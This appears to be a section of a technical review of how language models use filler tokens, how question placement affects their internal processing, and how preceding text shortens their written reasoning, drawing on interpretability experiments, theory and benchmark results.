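A second task from the same paper resembles a document followed by a question. The model reads a list of numbers scrambled by one of ten rules, but only the last token tells it which rule, so it can't unscramble the numbers as it reads. It then has to count the pairs that sum to zero. The best models got 78.7% right when they answered immediately, 93.6% with filler after the rule and 95.1% with written working. The filler included a copy of the scrambled numbers, so it gave the model a second reading as well as extra tokens. Filler still provided about 90% of the benefit of written working, even though no unscrambled numbers appeared in the text.

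### Filler tokens in newer models

By December 2025, some models could benefit from filler without any special training. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 saw ten worked examples and then had to answer competition maths problems immediately. There were 907 problems, mostly from middle-school contests. Opus 4.5 got 45% right with nothing added and 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem several times also gave 51%, as did adding 300 words of lorem ipsum (placeholder Latin). Rows of dots gave 50%.

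The prompt in this experiment described the filler as extra space for the model to process the problem. Changing that description made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's score, so the effect seems to come from the filler tokens and not from how the prompt describes them. Very long filler often lowered scores again. Weaker models, such as Qwen3-235B, gained more reliably from repeats than from filler, while the strongest models gained about equally from both.

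Baherwani and colleagues tested each of 13 models on 1,000 nested arithmetic problems and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
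| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Changes of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, so GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B show no clear gain on either task. The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, which may have left mostly easy problems.

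The choice among 17 kinds of filler also mattered a great deal for some models. At one filler length, Qwen3-235B did worse with 13 of the 17 when the prompt had no worked examples, but better with all 17 when it had ten examples that also contained filler. Lists of animals cut the multiplication score of Qwen3.5-397B from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote long texts. That drop has nothing to do with how much computation the filler allows, and some of the smaller gains and losses may also come from changes in how the model behaves.

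### Why two padding experiments disagree

Full stops did not help the models that Leviathan and colleagues tested, while dots helped Opus 4.5 on the competition problems. The two experiments differ in at least four ways.

One obvious difference is that most of the models in the earlier experiment were older or smaller than Opus 4.5. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier experiment included DeepSeek V3, and *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports large gains from filler in a model of that name.

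The tasks probably matter more. Most of the standard tests that Leviathan and colleagues used were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, which depend on whether the model knows the relevant fact. Filler has helped most on arithmetic and on questions that combine several facts, where the model must find intermediate results before answering.

The answer format was also looser in the earlier experiment. Leviathan and colleagues asked the models not to reason, but didn't force them to give the answer first. A model that writes even a line of working before its answer gets extra passes through its layers, so it may benefit less from filler. In the experiments that found gains, the answer had to follow the filler directly.

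Finally, the models in the later experiments saw five or ten worked examples, each with filler between the problem and the answer. The padding prompt published by Leviathan and colleagues has no such examples, and it includes an instruction to ignore the full stops because they are irrelevant. The wording may not matter much, since descriptions of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. The lack of examples might matter more, given how much examples changed the results for Qwen3-235B.

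The tasks and the worked examples seem the most likely reasons for the disagreement. But nobody has varied all four factors in one experiment, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

### Filler before the question

If filler tokens help by letting the model do more computation on the problem, they should help only when they come after it. Because of the causal mask, hidden states at filler tokens before the problem can't depend on it, so the computation at those positions can't be specific to that problem.

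In the main tests, filler placed before the question did not clearly improve accuracy. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, Opus 4.5 multiplied correctly 71.8% of the time with no filler, 80.7% with the word "pause" repeated after the question and 73.4% with the same filler before it. On arithmetic, the scores were 45.8%, 52.5% and 44.2%. The small differences between no filler and early filler could be due to chance. Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from early filler.

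*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) seems to conflict with this. It reports that long strings of punctuation before the query improved scores on reasoning tasks. The paper attributes the gain to a change in the first layer's feed-forward network, where fewer values are close to zero and the values vary more, rather than to extra room for computation. Changing these values directly, without adding any tokens, also improved scores. Filler before a question can therefore alter how the model processes the question, even though the model can't process the question at the filler's positions.

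A similar effect might also explain some of the benefit of filler after a question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B, which multiplied correctly 57.3% of the time with no filler or worked examples and 60.9% after a row of numbers. When they blocked the numbers from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have used the numbers to work on the multiplication, so the gain in this case must have had another source. This is a good reason not to treat every gain from filler as hidden reasoning.

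### What models compute at the filler positions

The evidence that some models do use filler to work on the problem comes from looking inside them. Brauer and colleagues studied two large open-weights models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions with clear intermediate results. Some questions ask for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and others give a short chain of equations. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a favourable amount of it.

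| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter in the name of a place or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well for DeepSeek V3 on the first task, but numbers or letters in scrambled order gave scores about 10 points lower. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

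Brauer and colleagues first measured attention. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the answer position in DeepSeek V3 went to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, and 18% went to the filler when there were 100 dots. In the middle layers, 5–12% of the attention from the filler positions went to the question. Information seems to have moved from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

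Next they decoded the hidden states at the dots into words and numbers with the logit lens, which applies the step that normally turns the top hidden state into the next token. For the sum of two facts, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

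A number that researchers can read from a hidden state may play no part in the answer. To test whether it did, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. This moved the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th place among the second run's candidate answers, and the second run gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, copying changed the answer in 35% of cases but produced the first question's answer in only 6% of cases. The dots clearly influence the answer, although they don't determine it alone.

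The location of the information mattered too. For the sum of two facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read. This had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

When the model solved the equations with dots as filler, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers as with no filler, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison is visual and covers only one task, but it fits the idea that filler adds width and not depth. Filler can still help with a chain of four or five equation steps. About 60 layers are enough for such a chain, but the model may not carry out every step reliably at a single position.

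If a model can work on a question while processing a row of dots, it might also do so while processing a document that follows the question. Lorem ipsum helped Opus 4.5 as much as numbers did, so the tokens don't have to be blank or repetitive. A real document probably leaves less capacity for this work, because the model also has to process the document's content, and the lower scores with scrambled filler suggest that less predictable text interferes. The model could also do only the steps that don't need the document, such as recalling a fact that the question mentions. None of these experiments used a document as filler, so this remains a guess.

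### What theorems about padding allow and exclude

Theorists have worked out how much a transformer could gain in principle from blank filler tokens, which they call padding. They ask which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve at every input length, given the right weights. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) answers this for a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention operation uses only the tokens with the highest score. If the padding can grow as any fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰.

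TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate computes an AND, an OR or a majority vote over any number of inputs. Researchers already knew that padded transformers can't solve problems outside this class, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they can solve every problem in it.

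The construction generalises the method for 3SUM. To determine whether some three items in a list of n have a certain property, the transformer can use n³ padding tokens, one for each ordered triple of positions. For a list of 100 items, that is a million tokens. Each token checks its own triple, and attention then counts how many have the property. A statement about k positions needs nᵏ tokens.

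Padding can't add consecutive steps. Under widely held conjectures, TC⁰ excludes problems such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, so no amount of padding would let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve them for inputs of every size. Written reasoning can overcome this limit, and so can running the same layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer can solve the network problem if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

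London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that padding lets some transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. The proof covers transformers whose internal numbers have limited precision and whose vectors are fairly short. They also trained two-layer transformers to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The models learned this with padding but seemed unable to learn it without. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of attention and other vector lengths, and finds that numerical precision matters most. With fixed precision, padded transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

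In an intermediate result that applies directly to prompt order, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with a causal mask can reproduce the output of one without a mask if L × n padding tokens follow the input, where L is the number of layers and n is the number of input tokens. The first block of n padding tokens reproduces what the unmasked model's first layer would compute for each input token, including information from later tokens. The second block uses those results to reproduce the second layer, and so on through the last layer. For the running example and a 32-layer model, this takes 32,640 padding tokens. With that much padding, a model could in principle process a question and a lease as if each could draw on the other from the start, whichever came first.

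The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The small models trained on 3SUM had the capacity to use dots, but learned to do so only from the right demonstrations. A model needs to learn much less to benefit from prompt repetition, because the second copy contains the words it needs to process again, and it has already been trained to interpret words using earlier text. This may be why repetition helped weaker models more reliably than blank filler did.

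## Measurements inside the model

When the question comes before the lease, the model can use it at all 1,000 document positions, but a correct answer doesn't show whether the model did. Researchers can check by comparing the hidden states of the same material with and without a task in front of it. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states, or they can replace the states and see whether the answer changes.

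### Reading a word's letters from its hidden states

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used probes on single words instead of documents. They gave 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, eleven tasks about the spelling of English words, such as naming the last letter of "cat". For comparison, they put the same words into a sentence that contains no task: "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." They trained probes on the hidden states at the word's tokens and at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. They then tested the probes on words not used in training.

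A probe can score well by relying on a word's length and its set of letters, which narrow down what its last letter could be. Acharya and colleagues therefore fitted predictors that used only such facts, without hidden states, and subtracted the best predictor's accuracy from the probe's. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the 16 models.

| Property | Word's own tokens, no question | Last prompt token, no question | Last prompt token, with question |
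|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

The word's own tokens carry a lot of signal about its letters, even when the prompt has no question about them. For the last letter, 73% of that signal is already in the starting vectors, before the first layer, and the signal doesn't reliably increase with model size.

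The question adds a signal at the last prompt token. On the four tasks that depended most on the question, this signal grew by 9 to 19 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. In the first quarter of the layers, the question's effect was about the same in small and large models, so all of the growth came from later layers. In the smallest Qwen model, the last prompt token carried less information about the word's last letter than the word's own tokens did (25.7 points against 30.7), but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it carried more (43.4 against 34.4).

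Most of the added signal was specific to the question. For the last letter, 70% of the added signal appeared only when the prompt asked for that letter. A question about a different property of the word accounted for 8%, and a prompt that merely ended with "The answer is" accounted for the other 22%. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens of the word, or rewrite existing information so that a probe can read it more easily.

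### Does an early question change the word's own states?

The prompt "The last letter of the word 'cat' is" puts the question before the word, so the model could have used the question to process the word differently. At first it seemed to do so. A probe on the word's tokens identified the last letter more accurately after the question than in the neutral sentence in all 16 models, by an average of 6.2 points.

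But the two prompts also differ in other ways before the word, so Acharya and colleagues ran a follow-up with success criteria set in advance. They added a prompt that puts the word before the question: 'In the word "cat", the last letter is'. Here the question can't affect the states of the word's tokens, so those states should match the ones in the neutral sentence, unless merely changing the opening from "The word" to "In the word" also affects them.

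| Property | Gain from putting the question before the word instead of after it | Models with a gain | Gain from "In the word" over "The word" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +2.1 | 11 of 16 | +4.1 |
| Most frequent letter | +1.9 | 15 of 16 | +2.0 |
| First letter | +0.7 | 11 of 16 | −1.4 |
| Word length | +8.9 | 16 of 16 | +6.3 |

The prediction was a gain in at least 12 models for both the last letter and the most frequent letter, and it failed for the last letter. The control required that changing the opening shift accuracy by less than 2 points, and it failed for both letters. Two thirds of the original 6.2-point gain came from the words "In the", which contain no question. Acharya and colleagues conclude that an early question does not change the word's encoding any more than an arbitrary change of prefix does.

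This is a fair reading of the letter tasks, but it fits word length less well. The gain for length was four times as large and occurred in every model. Length is also the only property in the table that the word's tokens hardly reveal without a question, so a question has the most room to make a difference there. However, the question is longer than "In the", and that alone could shift the states more and produce the gain. A better control would be an unrelated question of the same length. Without that control, the experiment gives no good evidence that models prepare the word for the question, but it doesn't rule this out.

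### What the probes could have missed

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. It will miss an answer that the model stores in a more complicated form or at a position the researchers didn't test. A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open models on German texts written by humans and by AI, using versions of each model from before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

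The character tasks are also a narrow test of the idea. The last letter of "cat" is "t" whatever the prompt asks, and most of that information comes with the token, so a question can add little. Whether a clause answers a question about a lease depends on both the clause and the question, so the model can work it out at the clause only if the question comes first. A probe for a fixed property of the word would not detect whether the model had marked the word as what the user asked for. The words were also only three to nine letters long, so the model had a few positions at most to work on the question before it had to answer.

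### Marks on items that match an early question

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, 2025) found such a mark in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They asked the model to pick an item from a short list, such as the fruit among a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, and put the question either before or after the list.

When the question came last, the model matched the list items to the requested category at the end of the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced this matching to 79 attention heads (the attention operations that a layer runs in parallel), fewer than 2% of the model's total. At the last tokens, the queries in these heads encode the requested category and match the keys of items in it. When the researchers copied the queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt requesting a vehicle from a different list, the model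 named the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. Disabling the 79 heads cut accuracy to 22.5% on questions that the model had answered correctly, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%.

When both prompts put the question first, copying the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model had already checked each item while processing it and stored the result in the item's hidden states. To test this, they replaced every item's hidden states with those of the same word from a text without a question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first, but only to 96.1% when it came last.

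Removing states can hurt a model for many reasons, so they also tried to plant the mark on a wrong item. They replaced that item's states with its states from a run whose question it did answer, and made sure that no other item carried a mark. They also replaced the early-layer states at the end of the prompt with those from a run with a third question. The model then chose the planted item, although that item answered neither the question in the prompt nor the third question. When the question came last, planting the mark had almost no effect.

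The results of these interventions conflict with the general claim that models encode material the same way whether or not they know the task. They are also stronger evidence than a probe's results, because changing the states changed the answer in the way the researchers had predicted. In this task, when the question comes early, later positions use it, and the model relies on what it computes there.

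The extra use of the question did not improve the answers. The Llama model scored 99.3% in both orders, and the scores of three smaller models differed between orders by about a point at most. The model seems to do much the same matching in either order, but at the items when the question comes first and at the end of the prompt when it comes last. This split isn't complete, since accuracy without the marks was 46%, well above what guessing would give with the five or six items in a typical list. Queries copied from question-first prompts into question-last prompts also worked 40% of the time, so the heads that do the matching at the end remain partly active when the question comes first.

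Several things could explain the difference from the letter experiments. The Llama model is five times as large as the largest model that Acharya and colleagues tested, and marking one item is useful in a list but not in a prompt with one word. The result fits the earlier experiment in which models found a random key almost perfectly when the prompt gave the key both before and after the list of pairs. But deciding that a peach is a fruit takes one simple check. In the experiments where Ok and Lee blocked attention and copied states, the models had to compare answer options with a passage, and they seemed to do little of this at the passage's tokens. Asking "When does it end?" about a lease is probably closer to the list task, at least if the lease has one clause with an obvious end date.

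Early text can also affect the answer by routes other than the material in between. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) studied prefixes of trained vectors that change a model's verdict on a syllogism, a short argument with two premises and a conclusion. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, the researchers restored the original hidden states at one layer. Restoring them at every prompt token after the prefix undid 79% of the prefix's effect on the score of the answer it favoured, but restoring only the syllogism's tokens undid almost none. The prefix's influence at that layer therefore did not depend on the syllogism's states alone. The test covers only one layer, and a string of trained vectors is not an instruction, so the result is weak evidence about whether a question in words would work the same way.

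### Preparation or by-product

If a model marks the peach as soon as it reads it, the reason it learned to do so isn't obvious. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, and knowing that the peach is the fruit hardly helps to predict that the next item is a scooter. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why hidden states contain information that is useful later. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some features specially for later tokens, even if they don't help to predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes features that help to predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful for later tokens.

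Ordinary training can encourage pre-caching. When the model makes a bad prediction at token j, training adjusts the computation at token j and also the computation at every earlier token i that fed into it. The total adjustment follows the gradient

Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

where ℓ_j is the error (called the loss) at token j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at token i. The terms with j greater than i reward the model for preparing something at token i that helps later. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier states, but nothing in its training encourages it to make those states useful for later tokens. The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much the ordinary one gains from preparation.

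The first experiment used a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position, the model received a random number x and a switch. With the switch off, it had to output x, and with the switch on, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer model can do this well if it computes the sine of each number on arrival and adds up the stored values later. Ordinary training produced this method even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and a given sine had less than a 10% chance of being needed. At that 1% rate, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic model had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

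Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues took this as support for breadcrumbs in small models. In the Pythia models, however, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest they trained. On multiplication problems, they also found signs that models need pre-caching to use filler tokens.

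The small gap in GPT-2 is poor evidence about how a current model reads a lease after a question, because today's models are far larger and these experiments used texts of only 64 tokens with no separate task. If the trend with size continues, larger models should prepare more. That would fit the marks in a 70-billion-parameter model, but one result from one model can't establish the link.

### What newer studies add to the two hypotheses

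In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature where the feature helps predict the next token, it will also compute it at positions where it has no immediate use.

They measured how much each source contributed in a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model kept track of some squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing had contributed to this, and the estimate for sharing was higher (a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on their scale, against 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching). The marks on list items could have a similar origin, though Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't study how the marks arise in training.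 A model might learn to check words against a request because this helps when it is about to write the answer, and then run the same check on items in a list.

Rofin and colleagues also tested the two original hypotheses in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many separate features. They removed each feature at one token and compared the effect on the prediction of the next token with the effect on later predictions. A feature that mainly affects later predictions is a candidate for pre-caching. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens further ahead from a hidden state, and checked which features it relied on. At every distance up to five tokens, the map relied less on the pre-caching candidates than on features that serve the next token. If models looked ahead by pre-caching, it should have relied most on the candidates.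 Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The result applies only to the ability to guess upcoming words from a hidden state. It does not cover other information the state might hold, such as a mark on a list item or a note that a clause concerns the end of a lease. The same paper shows that preparation of some kind matters a great deal for text. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories, the myopic ones had a higher loss (3.29) than the ordinary ones (2.53). Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both, so the myopic models' weakness was not in simple grammar. In Gemma 2, features that mostly affected later predictions and features that mostly affected the next one were both unusually often related to code and other formal text.

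How far ahead models prepare also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models either on sentences from an artificial grammar or on finding a path through a network. They compressed all the hidden states of the prompt into a short code, did the same for the final-layer state before each token of the answer, and calculated how much the prompt's code revealed about each of the others. In the grammar task, this amount fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, whereas in path-finding it stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, the prompt's states revealed more about the second intermediate stop than about the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

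The path-finding prompts also had a second correct path and a decoy, which shared no stops with each other. On short paths, when the model answered correctly with one path, its internal states over the prompt carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, which the model solved 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. The model apparently processed more of the network than its answer needed.

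The prompts listed the network's connections in random order and contained no question, but the start and the goal were always the same two points. Training had therefore fixed the task before the model processed the first connection, much as a task-first prompt would. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed the states of the whole prompt together, so their measure can't separate preparation at the connections from preparation at the last token. A model given its task only at the end of the prompt could have done the same work at that last token.

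## Experiments on what the model writes

Counting reasoning tokens comes closer to measuring how much work a model does on a task than using probes or copied states, which can locate the work but don't measure its amount. Each reasoning token adds another pass through the layers, so a model that writes half as many tokens about a problem does roughly half as much computation in sequence.

### The same problem with other text before it

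In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) counted the reasoning tokens that five models wrote about the same problems in four settings. In the first, the prompt held only a short instruction and the problem. In the second, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before both. In the third, the problem came in the second turn of a conversation, after a turn about an unrelated problem. In the fourth, the prompt held two independent problems, and the researchers halved the token total. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens, with accuracy in brackets, on 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

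| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | One of two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 16,415 (67.8%) | 17,404 (67.0%) | 20,165 (62.4%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 6,252 (67.0%) | 7,530 (71.0%) | 5,635 (52.8%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 11,876 (64.0%) | 19,831 (69.3%) | 17,408 (64.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 (82.8%) | 19,879 (80.3%) | 21,693 (82.5%) | 13,653 (67.0%) |
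| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 23,380 (70.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) | 19,630 (65.0%) |

After the Shakespeare text, every model wrote less about the problem and solved fewer problems. The more a model shortened its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost, from Gemini (14% fewer tokens, 2.5 points lower accuracy) to gpt-oss (51% fewer tokens, 9.8 points lower). Kimi wrote slightly more in the second turn of a conversation than it did for the problem alone, although the paper reports shorter reasoning in all the altered settings.

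Shorter reasoning didn't always reduce accuracy much. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Gemini wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens in a second turn (3,334 against 12,927), but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Most of the missing reasoning was apparently unnecessary for those questions. But when gpt-oss answered the same questions after the Shakespeare text, it wrote two thirds less reasoning and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

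Difficulty explains part of this variation. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the maths problems 50 times each with Gemma and gpt-oss, and grouped the problems by how often the model solved them when they appeared alone in the prompt. When the problems came after the Shakespeare text, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones.

The effect also occurred with shorter texts and with texts about mathematics. On an easier set of maths problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18%, and longer texts shortened it by half. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare's plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss wrote slightly less and were about as accurate.

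### Less checking after a first answer

The models didn't seem to misunderstand the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues looked through the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, and found only brief mentions of the plays. In one, the model considered whether a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, concluded that it didn't, and continued with the algebra.

The reasoning shrank mostly after the model had first stated a possible answer. Given a problem on its own, Qwen3-32B reached that point after 797 tokens on average and then wrote another 2,624. When the problem came after the Shakespeare text, it reached its first answer after 698 tokens, 12% fewer, and then wrote another 1,677, which is 36% fewer. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, the part after the first answer shrank by about half, while the part before it hardly changed. The models therefore still worked out an answer but did less to check it.

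Shorter checking could result from the earlier reasoning, for example if the model had written it more confidently. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of text in front of the problem. Qwen3-32B ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often begins a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without added text and in 5% of those with 16,000 added tokens. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

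The paper reports the same trend in two other models, but its figures for Gemma only partly support this. Gemma's reasoning ended about equally often with and without the long text, and considerably more often when earlier conversation turns came before the problem.

The models also rated the same reasoning more highly when more text came before the problem. When Rodionov and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how likely its unfinished solutions were to be right, it gave the top rating to 62% of them with the problem alone and 90% with 16,000 added tokens. Higher confidence could lead a model to check its answer less, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the early stops.

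Forcing the models to check their work helped somewhat. The researchers took reasoning written after the Shakespeare text, added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" and had the model continue. With the plays still in the prompt, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, it rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it achieved on the problems alone. Qwen3.5 scored 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well below its original 74.5%. Missing checks therefore account for more of the loss in Gemma than in Qwen3.5.

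Prompting gpt-oss to make the greatest possible effort made it write about 14% more both with and without the Shakespeare text, so the plays still halved its reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues had more success with training. They trained an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters on a tenth of its original reasoning examples, with irrelevant text or conversation turns in front of about three quarters of them. The plays cut the model's reasoning from 2,671 to 1,908 tokens before this training, and from 2,869 to 2,806 afterwards.

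Training can therefore change at least part of the shortening, so it isn't entirely a fixed result of how attention works. The version of Olmo that answers without a thinking phase wrote longer replies after the plays. But the retrained model's accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8% when the plays came first, almost as large a drop as before retraining. The added text must also lower accuracy in some way that doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning.

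### Why this is not yet a test of order

These results don't establish that models think less about a problem when it comes late in the prompt, because putting text before the problem also makes the prompt longer. A test of order would compare two prompts of the same length, one with the plays before the problem and one with the plays after it. Rodionov and colleagues didn't run the second version in the main experiments or the appendices.

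The missing test would put the plays after the problem, and each possible result would support a different explanation. If the models wrote as little as they did with the plays first, the cause would be the prompt's length or strangeness, and order would be irrelevant. If they wrote as much as they did for the problem alone, the cause would be text before the problem, perhaps because it changed the problem's hidden states. If they wrote even less than with the plays first, the distance between the problem and the reasoning might also matter.

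Distance can't explain the results with the plays in front, because the problem always came last in the prompt. This also means that putting a task last, as Anthropic and Google advise for long inputs, doesn't guarantee that the model will reason about it at length. The advice could still be right, since the models might have reasoned even less, or less well, with the problem first.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares how well models solve the same problem when it is at the end of long filler text and when it is in the middle. With 64,000 tokens of text, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 96% when the problem was at the end and 8% when it was in the middle. On school science questions with 8,000 tokens of text, all nine models scored 6 to 40 points lower when the question was in the middle, but only one of these drops was statistically significant.

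These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models wrote less about a problem in the middle. The models may also have had trouble telling which question to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost unaffected when the filler included solutions but did badly when the filler contained only questions, which would fit this explanation.

### Several problems in one prompt

Researchers can also compare early and late positions by putting several tasks in one prompt. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, gave 34 models up to twelve problems at once, followed by an instruction to answer them one by one. Each problem appeared equally often in every position, so differences in difficulty couldn't favor one position.

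DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.2% of a set of easy school maths problems, both when given them one at a time and when given several together. On problems from a 2024 competition, its accuracy fell from 81.7% for single problems to an average of 52.5% for groups of two to five. The accuracy of R1-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell from 54.2% to 16.5%. Models were generally more accurate on the earlier problems in a prompt, and accuracy on the later ones tended to fall as Pan and colleagues added more problems.

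Some of the later problems got no reasoning at all. DeepSeek-R1 tended to concentrate on the first problem despite the instruction to answer each one. Its two main types of failure on the competition problems were omitted problems and mistakes in reasoning, with a combined share of 42%. An omission is the most extreme case of a model processing one task less than another. But the model may omit problems because it tends to stop once it has an answer to give, which would hurt whichever problem it had left until last.

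A long attempt at the first problem could also leave too few tokens for the others. Pan and colleagues limited each reply to 32,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 128,000 made almost no difference. R1-7B went from 16.5% to 16.2% on the competition problems, and a version with 32 billion parameters went from 52.5% to 52.8%. Another small model, Light-R1-7B, often failed because it hit the limit or repeated the same phrase endlessly, but a higher limit would not help a model stuck in a loop.

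A model can divide its effort badly even when it has plenty of room to write. R1-7B wrote a great deal about the first problem even when others followed, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and other models that did well wrote less about it than when it was the only problem. Training models to reason more briefly helped them solve groups of problems. One model trained this way solved 88.2% of a set of maths problems when given them one at a time, compared with 93.0% for R1-7B. With nine problems in each prompt, it solved 66.0% and R1-7B solved 49.4%.

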